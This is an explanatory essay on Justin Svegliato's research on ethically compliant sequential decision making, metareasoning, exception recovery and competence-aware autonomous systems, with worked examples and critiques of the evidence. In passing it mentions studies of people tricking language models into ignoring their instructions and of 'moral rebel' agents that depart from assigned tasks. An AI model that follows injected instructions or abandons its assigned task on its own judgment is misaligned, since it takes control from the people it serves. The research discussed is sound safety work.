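# Justin Svegliato on ethical compliance, metareasoning and AI safety

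## Svegliato's work and its place at CHAI

Justin Svegliato is a computer scientist who studies how autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and robots, make decisions over time. He earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Shlomo Zilberstein, and in late 2021 he joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. One main idea in the work he presented there is that an autonomous system should keep its moral principles separate from its task objective, so that, for example, a faster trip cannot make up for a moral violation. Another is that the system should monitor its own decision making and switch to another procedure when the assumptions behind that decision making fail.

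Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded CHAI in 2016 and directs it. Russell (2022), in *CHAI 2022 Progress Report*, says CHAI aims to turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems, which people can still control when the systems match or exceed them at making decisions. CHAI proposes that machines should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. The wider problem of making a machine's behaviour serve what people actually want or value is called value alignment, and it has no settled definition more specific than that. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 research articles, calls it an "ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents", which suggests that a designer cannot complete it before the machine goes into use.

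### How a car chooses its speed

Most of Svegliato's work is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions over time made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, the main ethics paper of 2021, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, works through the example of a self-driving car in detail.

A state is everything the model records about the car's situation at one moment. It consists of the car's location or, once the car is on a road, the type of road, the car's speed and whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy. The actions are to turn onto a road, accelerate to a chosen speed, cruise, or stay put. The car can choose the speed limit, 10 miles per hour under it, or 10 over it. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, when the car turns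 onto a road, it meets light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. The reward R(s, a, s′) is a number attached to each such step. In this model, each second on the road lowers the reward.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. "Drive at high speed whatever the pedestrians are doing" is a policy. So is "drive at the limit when traffic is light and below it when traffic is heavy". The value of a policy from some state is the total reward it can expect from there on, with each later step multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

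V\*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V\*(s′)]

The value of a state is the reward for taking the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might follow.

On a mile of city street with a limit of 25 miles per hour, a car that starts from rest needs roughly 243 seconds at 15 miles per hour, 149 at 25 and 110 at 35, including two seconds of acceleration for every 10 miles per hour. Leaving the discount aside, the cautious policy takes about 168 seconds on average (0.8 × 149 + 0.2 × 243), while the fast policy always takes 110. Pedestrians appear in the states but not in the reward, so an algorithm that solves this MDP will send the car past a crowd at 35 miles per hour. In simulations that Svegliato and colleagues ran, the car with no ethical framework took the shortest route at high speed. Their remedy is a moral constraint separate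 from the reward.

The same example shows why a system might need to monitor itself. A designer has to list the possible states, and the list will leave some out. A policy that distinguishes only light from heavy pedestrian traffic has no entry for a deer stepping into the road. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, starts from this problem. Designers simplify their models to keep the computation manageable, so a system will eventually encounter a situation that its model can't resolve.

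### From Amherst to Berkeley

Svegliato's first degree, from Marist College, was in computer science and philosophy. The doctorate that followed was on metareasoning, in which a system monitors and controls its own reasoning. Zilberstein's group specialized in this subject. On its *Research* page at UMass Amherst, the group asks what it means for an agent to be rational when it lacks the knowledge or computing power to find the best action. Part of its answer is to take into account the time and computing power that thinking uses. A car that plans for longer may find a better route, but it stands still while it plans, so at some point it should stop planning and drive. Several of Svegliato's early papers are about how to choose that point. The later ones are about what a system should do when its plan no longer fits the world.

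By Svegliato's account, he defended his dissertation in October 2021 and began a postdoctoral fellowship under Russell the following month. Russell also lists him as a new postdoc in CHAI's report covering the period up to the end of 2021. Svegliato became a research scientist at Berkeley in August 2023 and joined Microsoft as a senior research scientist in July 2024.

His present position is uncertain. In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* page still listed him on its staff as a research scientist. That is weak evidence, because the same page still states that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018. Svegliato has described himself as affiliated with both Microsoft and UC Berkeley, so the Berkeley listing may be correct but incomplete. Microsoft is the more recent appointment and probably the main one, but no later source confirms that he still holds it.

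### Which papers came before CHAI

Nearly all of Svegliato's work on ethics predates his post at CHAI in Berkeley. The method first appeared in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, a two-page paper by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein for a European AI conference in summer 2020. The full version followed in February 2021 at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. Later that year, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, extended the method to ethical theories that need some account of whose interests count. All three papers list UMass Amherst as every author's address, and the first two acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation. The definitions, the driving simulations and the study with human developers were all published before Svegliato started work with Russell.

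The self-monitoring papers follow much the same pattern, with a little more overlap. The paper on exception recovery dates from 2019. Work on keeping a system safe while it carries out its task went to a workshop in spring 2021, and a robotics conference accepted a version in January 2022, two months into his new post. Competence-aware systems learn from a human authority how much they can do unsupervised and set their own level of autonomy to match. In December 2022, CHAI's *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022) announced a journal article on them as the work of CHAI's Justin Svegliato. He was at CHAI by then, but he and his UMass colleagues had already published a conference paper on the subject in 2020, with Connor Basich as first author.

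Calling all this human-compatible AI is therefore partly a later framing, but Svegliato showed signs of an interest in alignment well before moving to Berkeley.

The earliest links between Svegliato's work and AI safety are in the citations. In the 2020 paper, Svegliato and colleagues warn that systems with improvised ethical adjustments will eventually meet situations nobody foresaw and act against the values of the people they affect. They support this by citing *Alignment for Advanced ML Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In 2021 they also cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for the claim that a small change to an objective can produce a large change in behaviour, and a paper on AI alignment by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who took his doctorate at CHAI, and Gillian Hadfield. These references support the central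 argument for keeping ethics out of the reward, but the method comes from moral philosophy and the mathematics of constrained optimisation.

Svegliato also took the work to a safety audience early. researchr, an online bibliography, lists *Ethically Compliant Planning in Moral Autonomous Systems* among the papers of a 2020 workshop on AI safety, next to a paper on inferring rewards from human choices by CHAI's Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. The workshop accepted Svegliato's paper in June 2020, well over a year before the Berkeley post. The workshop covered a wide range of topics, though, and other papers on the list deal with attacks on image classifiers and the safety of decision trees.

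A workshop on ethical robots that Svegliato and Nashed chaired comes closer to a direct link. It took place on 1 October 2021, according to EasyChair's *ERS 2021* (2021), a month before the fellowship began. In the call for papers, Svegliato (2021) invited work on ethical compliance, value alignment and "human-compatible or beneficial AI systems". Hadfield-Menell was one of the organisers, and CHAI co-sponsored the $400 prize for the best paper. Svegliato evidently saw these topics as related, and had contacts at CHAI before he worked there. But the three topics are separate entries in a list of thirteen, and the call contains no argument that one of them serves another.

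Zilberstein's group at UMass Amherst lists the two ethics papers of 2021 on its research page under the heading "Human Compatible AI", the phrase in CHAI's name. I would not put much weight on this, because the heading also covers robots that make their intentions easy to read, fair ways of clustering data, and explanations of what an agent has done. The list also runs to 2024, so the group may have chosen the heading long after the papers came out.

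There appears to be no interview, talk or CHAI report in which Svegliato says outright how ethical compliance is meant to contribute to CHAI's programme. Underline has recordings of two conference presentations, *An integrated approach to moral autonomous systems* from 31 August 2020 and another from February 2021, but both present the UMass papers and date from before the move.

At Berkeley, Svegliato worked mostly on subjects other than ethical compliance. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, credits him with four papers over the year to May 2023, none of them on that subject. One is the competence-aware systems article, one surveys fairness in sequential decisions, and one concerns learning rewards from several human teachers. The fourth, *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), has Russell as a co-author but is metareasoning of the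 kind done at Amherst. A robot can save computing time by grouping similar states together, but this makes its policy worse, and the paper is about how the robot should balance the two as it operates. Svegliato still did some work on ethical compliance, and in January 2024 a robotics conference accepted an extension of it to systems that cannot fully observe their surroundings. By the middle of that year he was also publishing on CHAI's own theory of assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one objective that only the human knows at the start.

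### Two statements of the aim

According to his CHAI biography, Svegliato aims to build autonomous systems that can run for long periods in the open world in an "efficient, reliable, and ethical way". Russell used the same wording in 2022. The open world is the world outside the laboratory, where things happen that the designers did not model. In Svegliato's work, "efficient" refers to deciding how long to plan, "reliable" to recovering when a model fails, and "ethical" to complying with ethical theories, of which CHAI names utilitarianism, Kantianism and prima facie duties. This is a fair description of the research, though the main ethics paper leaves utilitarianism and Kantianism for future work.

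The statement contains nothing about human preferences or machines that learn what people want, the topics one would most expect in a CHAI biography. "Ethical" here means that the system complies with a theory, but the statement doesn't specify who picks the theory or what happens if people disagree with the choice.

Svegliato later described his goal as building "safe, intelligent agents" that make decisions in the open world using planning, reinforcement learning and large language models. AI assistants now come first among the applications, ahead of self-driving cars, humanoid robots and planetary rovers. The new description omits "ethical", "efficient", "reliable" and the reference to long periods of operation. "Safe" is a looser word than any of these. It could describe a rover that avoids ditches or an assistant that refuses to help with a crime, and it need not involve an ethical theory.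 The change fits his papers of the time, since by 2024 he was co-writing studies of how people trick language models into ignoring their instructions. It does not show that he gave up his earlier view of ethics.

Neither statement sounds much like CHAI's account of itself. CHAI's *Our Research* starts from the claim that optimisation alone will not produce humane AI, because nobody knows how to turn "be good for humanity" into an optimisation problem. Svegliato's ethics papers write ethical conduct into a far more modest optimisation problem, in which the system must complete its task as well as a stated moral principle allows. Developers supply that principle, and Svegliato and colleagues ask them to keep consulting the people who deal with the system.

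## Moral principles as constraints on the task

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons against lowering a self-driving car's reward whenever it speeds past pedestrians, which is the obvious way to make it slow down for them. One is the worry, already mentioned, about small changes to an objective. The other is that by using a single number for both travel time and moral violations, the developer decides how much travel time a violation is worth, perhaps without meaning to.

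Their alternative splits the system into three parts. The decision-making model is the MDP for the task and contains nothing moral. The ethical context holds the information that the ethics needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle, written ρ, is a function that labels a whole policy π moral or immoral in that context. An ethically compliant autonomous system follows the policy that solves this problem, where V(π) is the policy's value for the task:

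maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) = moral

Task value therefore ranks only the policies that pass the moral test. The price of morality is the task value lost through this restriction, and Svegliato and colleagues measure it at the state where the loss is largest. If no policy passes, they call the system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications, and to adjust the model or the ethical context only if that seems safe.

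Because ρ applies to whole policies, the method can plan ahead. An earlier design, Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, checks each action just before the system takes it. A governor could stop a car from speeding past a school but not send it down a different road five minutes earlier.

### From policies to a linear programme

Even a small MDP has far too many policies to test one at a time. Svegliato and colleagues instead describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the system takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. Finding the best policy then becomes a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns:

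maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

subject to Σₐ′ μ(s′, a′) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a) for every state s′, with every μ(s, a) ≥ 0

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation requires the discounted visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from earlier steps. Dividing μ(s, a) by its total over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes action a there.

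A moral principle adds one or more constraints on μ. If these are also weighted sums, as they are for all three theories in the paper, standard software still finds the exact optimum.

Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. The ethical context is a set F of forbidden states, and the policy may never take an action that has any chance of leading to one:

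T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f

This constraint is so strict that it rules out an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of a forbidden outcome. A developer who forbids collisions in a realistic model of traffic may therefore find that no policy satisfies it.

The theory of prima facie duties, from the philosopher W. D. Ross, recognises several duties that can conflict. Neglecting duty δ in state s incurs a penalty φ(δ, s), and the expected total over the trip may not exceed a tolerance τ:

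Σ μ(s, a) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σ φ(δ, s′) ≤ τ, where the last sum covers the duties neglected in s′

The simulated car has two duties, smooth operation and careful operation. It neglects the first by driving slowly in light traffic, and the second by speeding in any traffic or driving at the limit in heavy traffic. The mathematics is slightly inconsistent because the moral principle adds up penalties without discounting them, while occupancy measures are discounted. The programme therefore undercounts violations late in a long trip.

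In virtue ethics, the right act is what a virtuous person would do in the situation. The ethical context is a set of trajectories that record what a moral exemplar did in one state after another. The policy may take an action in a state only if an exemplar took that action in that state, so μ(s, a) is zero for every other pair of state and action.

### A speeding allowance on one road

Take a single road where traffic is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. The car needs 4 minutes if it drives fast and 6 at normal speed. Driving fast costs 1 penalty unit in light traffic and 3 in heavy traffic, and the expected penalty may not exceed 0.4. If x and y are the probabilities of driving fast in light and in heavy traffic, then:

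expected time = 6 − 1.6x − 0.4y

expected penalty = 0.8x + 0.6y ≤ 0.4

Driving fast saves 2 minutes in either kind of traffic, but the penalty is three times as large in heavy traffic. The car should therefore use its whole allowance in light traffic, driving fast half the time there (x = 0.5) and never in heavy traffic (y = 0). It averages 5.2 minutes, compared with 4 for an unconstrained car, so the average loss is 1.2 minutes. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the loss in the worst state, which here is the 2 minutes lost in heavy traffic.

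The developer could also put the penalty into the reward, counting each unit as w extra minutes. Driving fast is then worthwhile in heavy traffic only if 3w is less than 2, and in light traffic only if w is less than 2. As w rises, the expected penalty drops from 1.4 to 0.8 at w = 2/3 and from 0.8 to 0 at w = 2. A developer who wants an expected penalty of 0.4 will keep missing it while trying different weights. Between w = 1.99 and w = 2.01, the car goes from always speeding in light traffic to never speeding, which supports the worry that a small change to the reward can have a large effect.

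At exactly w = 2, however, driving fast in light traffic scores the same as driving at normal speed, so the constrained policy is also optimal for the blended reward. More generally, if the constraints are linear and some policy satisfies them, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that there are weights, one per constraint, at which the best constrained policy also maximises the blended reward. These weights are still exchange rates, but the solver calculates them from the limits. A weight of 2 means that one more unit of permitted penalty would save two minutes. For linear constraints, then, the gain is in how the developer specifies the behaviour, since the same policy is optimal for a blended reward with the right weights.

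The constraint is still a substantial gain over a weight. At w = 2, always speeding in light traffic and never speeding are also optimal, so the weight alone doesn't select the policy the developer wanted. Weights also go out of date. If a change to the road made driving fast save 3 minutes instead of 2, the constrained car would keep its expected penalty at 0.4, while the car with a weight of 2 would start speeding every time traffic was light, doubling its expected penalty to 0.8.

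The tolerance also permits some violations. The car in the example speeds on two trips in five and still counts as moral, because ρ depends only on the average. A heavier penalty does not ban a violation either. If driving fast in heavy traffic saved more than 6 minutes, the car would use its allowance there first, where the pedestrians are. Within the tolerance, a faster trip makes up for a violation, so a developer who wants a ban has to add forbidden states.

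The policy must also be able to randomise. Svegliato and colleagues mention the option of taking only the most frequent action in each state, but this can push the expected penalty above the allowance. With an allowance of 0.5, the best policy drives fast 62.5% of the time in light traffic. Always driving fast there raises the expected penalty to 0.8.

### The driving simulations

Svegliato and colleagues ran the car on three navigation tasks in a simulated city with streets, county roads and highways. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the unconstrained policy's value.

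| Theory | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No driving above the limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Also no driving at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
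| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The price runs from about 7% to 94%. The highest figure comes from the proactive exemplars, who avoid highways and stay away from the school and the college, which forces the car onto a different route. Svegliato and colleagues call the prices appropriate because they rise with more forbidden states and fall with more tolerance. But any correct solver would produce that pattern, since a tighter constraint can never improve the best available policy. The simulations are a good check on the software and show that a developer can calculate the price of a moral requirement before the car is on the road, but they are not evidence that the car's conduct is ethical.

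The last row doesn't fit the definition of the virtue-ethics principle. A policy passes if each of its actions matches some exemplar, so adding exemplars should permit more actions and lower the price, but it rose. Presumably the car had to imitate drivers who were both cautious and proactive, which is a different condition from the formula's.

The stricter divine-command setting and the cautious virtue-ethics setting reduce performance by exactly the same amount on all three tasks. In heavy traffic, both require the car to drive below the speed limit. In light traffic, the cautious exemplars drive at the limit, while the forbidden states leave the car free to drive at or below it. This extra freedom doesn't change the result, because driving more slowly would only delay the car. Under both theories the programme sets some occupancy measures to zero, and the ones that affect the result here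 are the same.

So in these two cases, the moral content comes from the developer's list of states or trajectories, and the theory's name adds very little. For example, on the npm page for *Morality.js*, the group's own software, `DivineCommandTheory` takes the list [0, 4, 10], which identifies forbidden squares on a grid. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their encodings are simplified and may miss nuances of the theories.

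The difficulty is common in machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical conduct into machines. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, warn that computer scientists who don't consult a philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation of a theory. For their survey of 49 papers, two philosophers and a computer scientist tried to identify the ethical theory each system embodied. After several rounds, they still disagreed on four of them.

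### The study with developers

If the main benefit is in specification, the user study matters more than the simulations. Svegliato and colleagues recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each received the model of the city and had to make the car meet the same requirements twice, once by changing the reward and once by filling in the ethical context for prima facie duties, in random order. The car was never to drive at high speed in heavy traffic. It could commit a lesser violation (high speed in light traffic or normal speed in heavy traffic) at most once per trip in expectation.

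Every policy built with the duties framework met the requirements and was as fast as they allowed, with exactly one expected violation. Most of the policies built by changing the reward failed, either because the car was faster but had more than one expected violation or because it had fewer than one and was needlessly slow. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the framework and 45 with the reward.

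This is encouraging, but with only seven people, one slow participant can shift the mean a lot. The choice of requirement is a bigger concern. "At most once in expectation" is already a limit on an expected total, which is what the duties framework takes as input. It is also the hardest kind of target to hit with a reward, because behaviour jumps from one level to another as the weight changes, as it did on the single road. A flat rule such as "never exceed the limit" would probably have narrowed the gap, since any large enough penalty enforces it. The study supports the claim that constraints make it easier to specify a budget of violations, but it didn't test whether they help with moral requirements that come in other forms, such as a resident's complaint or a paragraph of law.

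### Whose welfare counts

A list of duties also determines whom the ethics protects, often without anyone deciding it. A duty to stay in lane protects other motorists but may not protect cyclists and road workers. Nashed and colleagues address this with the moral community, the set of agents whose welfare counts. They propose that developers list its members and explicitly model each one's situation and welfare, partly because developers are less likely to forget a group they have to model.

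They then encode three more principles, each with a tolerance τ. Under their Golden Rule, no action may lower any member's expected welfare by more than τ. Under act utilitarianism, an action's expected total welfare must be within τ of the best available total. The veil of ignorance is John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own circumstances. To apply it, the developer picks facts to ignore, such as which lane a car is in. The car's expected outcome may then differ by at most τ from that of any vehicle whose situation is otherwise the same.

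In the test, two lanes merge into one, and a car with right of way can either let another vehicle in or continue. Without a moral principle, it always continues. Under act utilitarianism, it always gives way at tolerances below 1.8, decides case by case up to 3.8, and always continues above that. Under the Golden Rule, it decides case by case below 0.48 and always continues above that. The veil of ignorance allows no policy until the tolerance reaches somewhere between 1.5 and 1.78, depending on the facts ignored, after which the car can always continue. Under all of these theories, a high enough tolerance lets the car behave as it would without a moral principle, so choosing the tolerance is as much a moral decision as choosing the theory.

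The result also depends heavily on how well the car models other road users. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the model of how the car's actions affect them with a uniform guess, the car always continued under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, even at zero tolerance. It passed the moral test because, in its model, pushing ahead was no worse for others than giving way. The experiment's utilitarianism is also unusual because its moral community consists of the other vehicles, whereas Bentham would also have counted the car's own passengers.

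The computation needed to generate the constraints for these two principles grows with the number of members modelled and with the square of the number of states in each member's model, although four members with about 100 states each took under a second. Nashed and colleagues treat all the theories as equally plausible at the outset and leave the choice to the developer. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that considers several theories at once. Its test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

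### When the car cannot see everything

So far we have assumed that the car knows exactly what state it is in, but a real car has to infer from imperfect sensors whether there are pedestrians behind a parked van. The extension accepted for the 2024 robotics conference ICRA is for systems with this kind of uncertainty. The standard model is a partially observable MDP, in which the system assigns a probability to each state it might be in and acts on those probabilities. An absolute ban is hard to apply here because there is nearly always some chance of a forbidden state. A limit on expected penalties is more practical, but it also has a flaw.

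*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho et al., 2024) shows that the best policy under such a limit can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal partway through. Replanning along the way therefore often works badly.

This can happen on the single road even though the car there sees the traffic perfectly. Before it sets out, the car plans to drive fast half the time in light traffic and never in heavy traffic. Suppose it then sees the traffic and plans again with the same limit of 0.4. In light traffic, it now drives fast only 40% of the time. In heavy traffic, where the first plan allowed no fast driving, the limit now lets it drive fast about 13% of the time. The new plan is slower on average and more dangerous in heavy traffic. Ho et al. propose adding limits that depend on what has happened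 so far, which gave more desirable behaviour on benchmark problems.

### Enforcing rules at run time

Some recent work returns to checking conduct as it happens. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat yet. If their glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the situation and overrides the robot's planned tasks when a rule requires something else. De Sanctis and colleagues found that the enforcer kept the robot to its rules with negligible delay, both in simulation and on a real robot.

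The enforcer has a clear practical advantage because staff can add or remove a rule while the system is in use, and nobody has to supply transition probabilities for a whole day of patient care. Svegliato's method needs those probabilities, and the developer has to solve the programme again whenever the principle changes. In return, the developer learns in advance how much the principle will reduce performance on the task and whether any policy can satisfy it. Svegliato and colleagues' criticism of ethical governors also applies to the enforcer, since it responds to the present situation and doesn't plan ahead to avoid later trouble. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a method in between. The agent learns by trial and error, a filter removes actions that are likely to break a moral constraint, and an ordering of the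 agent's reasons, rather than the reward, settles conflicts between obligations.

All of these methods depend on a complete list of what is ethically relevant. De Sanctis and colleagues count the robot's situation as ethically acceptable when no rule applies, because they assume the rules cover everything relevant. Similarly, a set of forbidden states must include every state that should be forbidden.

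The care robot's rules can also require something outside its current task, such as calling a nurse during an exercise session. A car built by Svegliato's method can slow down or take another road, but it can't interrupt the trip to help an injured cyclist unless the developer has included that action in the model. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) studies agents that may depart from an assigned task when a moral obligation arises. Two of the designs combine the same utilitarian and rule-based reasoning, but only one is also designed to preserve its commitment to the task, and the two behave quite differently. Developers therefore have to decide how firmly a system should hold to its task, as well as which ethical theory it should follow. Svegliato's method fixes the first choice in advance, because the task is always the objective and the moral principle only limits how the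 system may pursue it.

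## Systems that monitor their own decision making

Svegliato's method uses a model to judge whether a policy is moral, so the judgment is only as accurate as the model. Suppose that, on the single road, dirt on a camera makes every crowd look like light traffic, in which the best policy drives fast half the time. The car now speeds past half the crowds it meets, and the true expected penalty rises from the permitted 0.4 to 0.7, although the policy is unchanged and still counts as moral. Staying within the allowance therefore also depends on detecting the camera failure.

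Svegliato has used metareasoning (a system's reasoning about its own reasoning) for efficiency, to decide how long a system should plan before it acts, and for safety, to detect when its model of the world is no longer accurate.

### Deciding how long to think

Many planning programs are anytime algorithms, which produce a usable plan quickly and improve it for as long as they run. Suppose a car has a 160-second route after one second of planning, a 150-second route after five seconds and a 148-second route after ten. Planning and driving together take 161, 155 or 158 seconds, so the car should stop planning after five. The difficulty is predicting how quickly the plan will improve. Earlier methods relied on extensive preparatory work to estimate this. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) predicted the improvement while the algorithm was running, and by 2020 Svegliato was using reinforcement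 learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to decide when to stop.

This part of his work draws on research done at Berkeley long before he moved there. UMass Amherst lists joint papers by Russell and Zilberstein on anytime algorithms from 1991 onwards, and Zilberstein received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1993.

In a 2022 paper, Nashed, Russell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice of model, using deep reinforcement learning to choose which similar states a robot should group together. The detailed model still exists, and the robot saves time by ignoring some of it, so more computation could recover what it ignored. But more planning can't help with something that is missing from every model the robot has.

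### Switching to an exception handler

*Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* is about what Svegliato and colleagues call exceptions, situations in which the assumptions of a system's main decision process fail. A secondary decision process, called an exception handler, then takes over. In their driving example, the main process plans a route over a map of intersections and assumes that nothing blocks the road. Separate handlers deal with static obstacles such as a parked car, dynamic obstacles that repeatedly stop and go, such as a garbage truck, and erratic obstacles such as an animal. A default handler gives control to the driver.

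Putting everything into one model would make it too large. Each handler's model has 40 states, which combine five positions relative to the obstacle with whether the left lane is open, whether the right lane is open and whether the obstacle is still blocking the way. With 30 intersections and three types of obstacle, a combined model would have 30 × 40³ states, or 1.92 million. The four separate models have 150 states in total. The metareasoning model that switches between them adds only 16, one for each combination of four waiting times and four obstacle conditions (none, static, dynamic or erratic).

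The car can't observe directly which of these possibilities is true, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. After taking action a and receiving observation ω, it updates the belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(a, s′, ω) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here O(a, s′, ω) is the probability of that observation if the new state is s′, and the results are scaled to add up to 1.

For example, a car comes up behind a stopped garbage truck. The navigation process runs for a fixed period and returns a signal that something is blocking the road. The car's belief might now be 50% that the obstacle is static, 40% that it is dynamic and 10% that it is erratic. The static handler would overtake at once, which is dangerous if the truck is about to pull out, so the car can first wait or edge forward to gather information. The truck rolls a few metres and stops again. If the chance of observing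 this is 2% for a static obstacle, 50% for a dynamic one and 60% for an erratic one, the belief shifts to 4%, 74% and 22%. The dynamic handler now takes over, and its policy is to pass with caution. When it finishes, it returns another signal. Navigation resumes if the truck no longer blocks the car; otherwise, the belief changes again, and the car may try another handler or call the driver.

The system decides what to do at each belief by comparing expected costs, and calling the driver carries a high penalty. This puts the driver's inconvenience on the same scale as the risk of mishandling an obstacle, the kind of trade-off that Svegliato's ethics papers try to avoid. If the designer sets the penalty too high, the car will call the driver too rarely in the doubtful cases where help matters most.

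The metareasoning model needs only four profiles of each handler, which give its cost and the probabilities of the state, the exception and the signal it will leave behind. Because the model doesn't represent how a handler works inside, a designer can add one without rebuilding the others. But someone has to estimate the profiles, and the system will overuse a handler whose profiles overstate how often it succeeds.

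### Twelve obstacles on one route

In simulation, Svegliato and colleagues sent the car along a route with three obstacles of each type and three unrecognised ones that only the driver could handle. They counted a collision or an endless wait as an incident.

| Handlers available | Incidents | Time driven autonomously | Calls to the driver | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
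| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Driver, static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic, erratic | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

Incidents fall to zero once the driver can take over, even before the car has any automated handler. This result nearly follows from the experiment's setup, because Svegliato and colleagues assume that the driver can deal with any exception. The 12 incidents in the top row are also expected, since a navigation model built for an empty road will fail at every obstacle.

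The automated handlers improve independence and speed. The figures imply that each call to the driver takes about 30 seconds, with about 15 spent on the obstacle and 8 on each of the two handovers. The automated handlers take 12 to 15 seconds per obstacle, about as long as the driver, so nearly all the time they save comes from avoiding handovers.

Svegliato and colleagues also ran the complete system on a prototype car on a real road, where it met a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. Nissan helped to fund the work, and two of the researchers worked at its Silicon Valley laboratory. The team calls the demonstration effective but does not report the number of runs, the number of failures or any times. The demonstration therefore shows that the method can run on a real car, but not how reliably it does so.

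They also prove that the car is "robust", meaning that every exception that may arise has a handler guaranteed to resolve it. They argue that the car can always stop and wait until the obstacle moves. This is reasonable for a garbage truck. It works for a parked car only if the model gives that car some chance of driving off, but the paper defines a static obstacle as one that stays in place permanently. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that the car can detect and identify.

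### Safety processes that run beside the task

The 2019 system handles one exception at a time, and exceptions that occur together and interact were left for future work. *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a different design, in which a task process carries out the task while several safety processes run in parallel, each responsible for one specified safety concern. The safety processes make recommendations, and a conflict resolver arbitrates between them. The system optimises both the severity of the safety concerns and the amount of interference with the task.

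Each safety process should rate every option, because a resolver given only their top choices can miss the best compromise. Suppose a planetary rover is crossing loose sand as a storm approaches. One process rates the danger of slipping as 0 at low speed, 1 at medium speed and 3 at high speed. Another rates the danger from the storm as 3, 1 and 0, because a slow rover will reach shelter too late. Medium speed has the lowest total danger and the lowest worst case, but neither process rates it safest. If each process reported only its top choice, the resolver would have to choose between low and high speed.

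The designer must also decide how to combine severity and interference. If severity always comes first, a rover may sit still all day to avoid a slight risk. If the designer uses a weighted sum instead, a valuable enough rock sample will justify any danger, which is the same exchange-rate problem found in the ethics papers.

Svegliato and colleagues applied the approach to planetary rover exploration and found it effective in simulation. They did not test it on a physical rover, so the evidence that it works outside a simulator is weaker for the rover than for the car. The method still suits a rover well because no driver is available to take over on another planet.

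### Learning how much to do alone

A robot that calls a person whenever it is in doubt may be safe, but it wastes the person's time. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues designed competence-aware systems to avoid this. Each system has several levels of autonomy, such as asking permission before it acts, acting under supervision or acting alone. It learns from people's feedback how likely they are to object to an action in a given situation, then chooses the level with the best expected result, taking into account the human help each level requires.

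Suppose that asking permission carries a penalty of 1 and that taking an action the person would have refused carries a penalty of 20. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of refusal is above 5%. After n approvals and no refusals, a simple estimate of that chance is 1/(n + 2). A robot that used this estimate would start acting without asking after 19 approvals.

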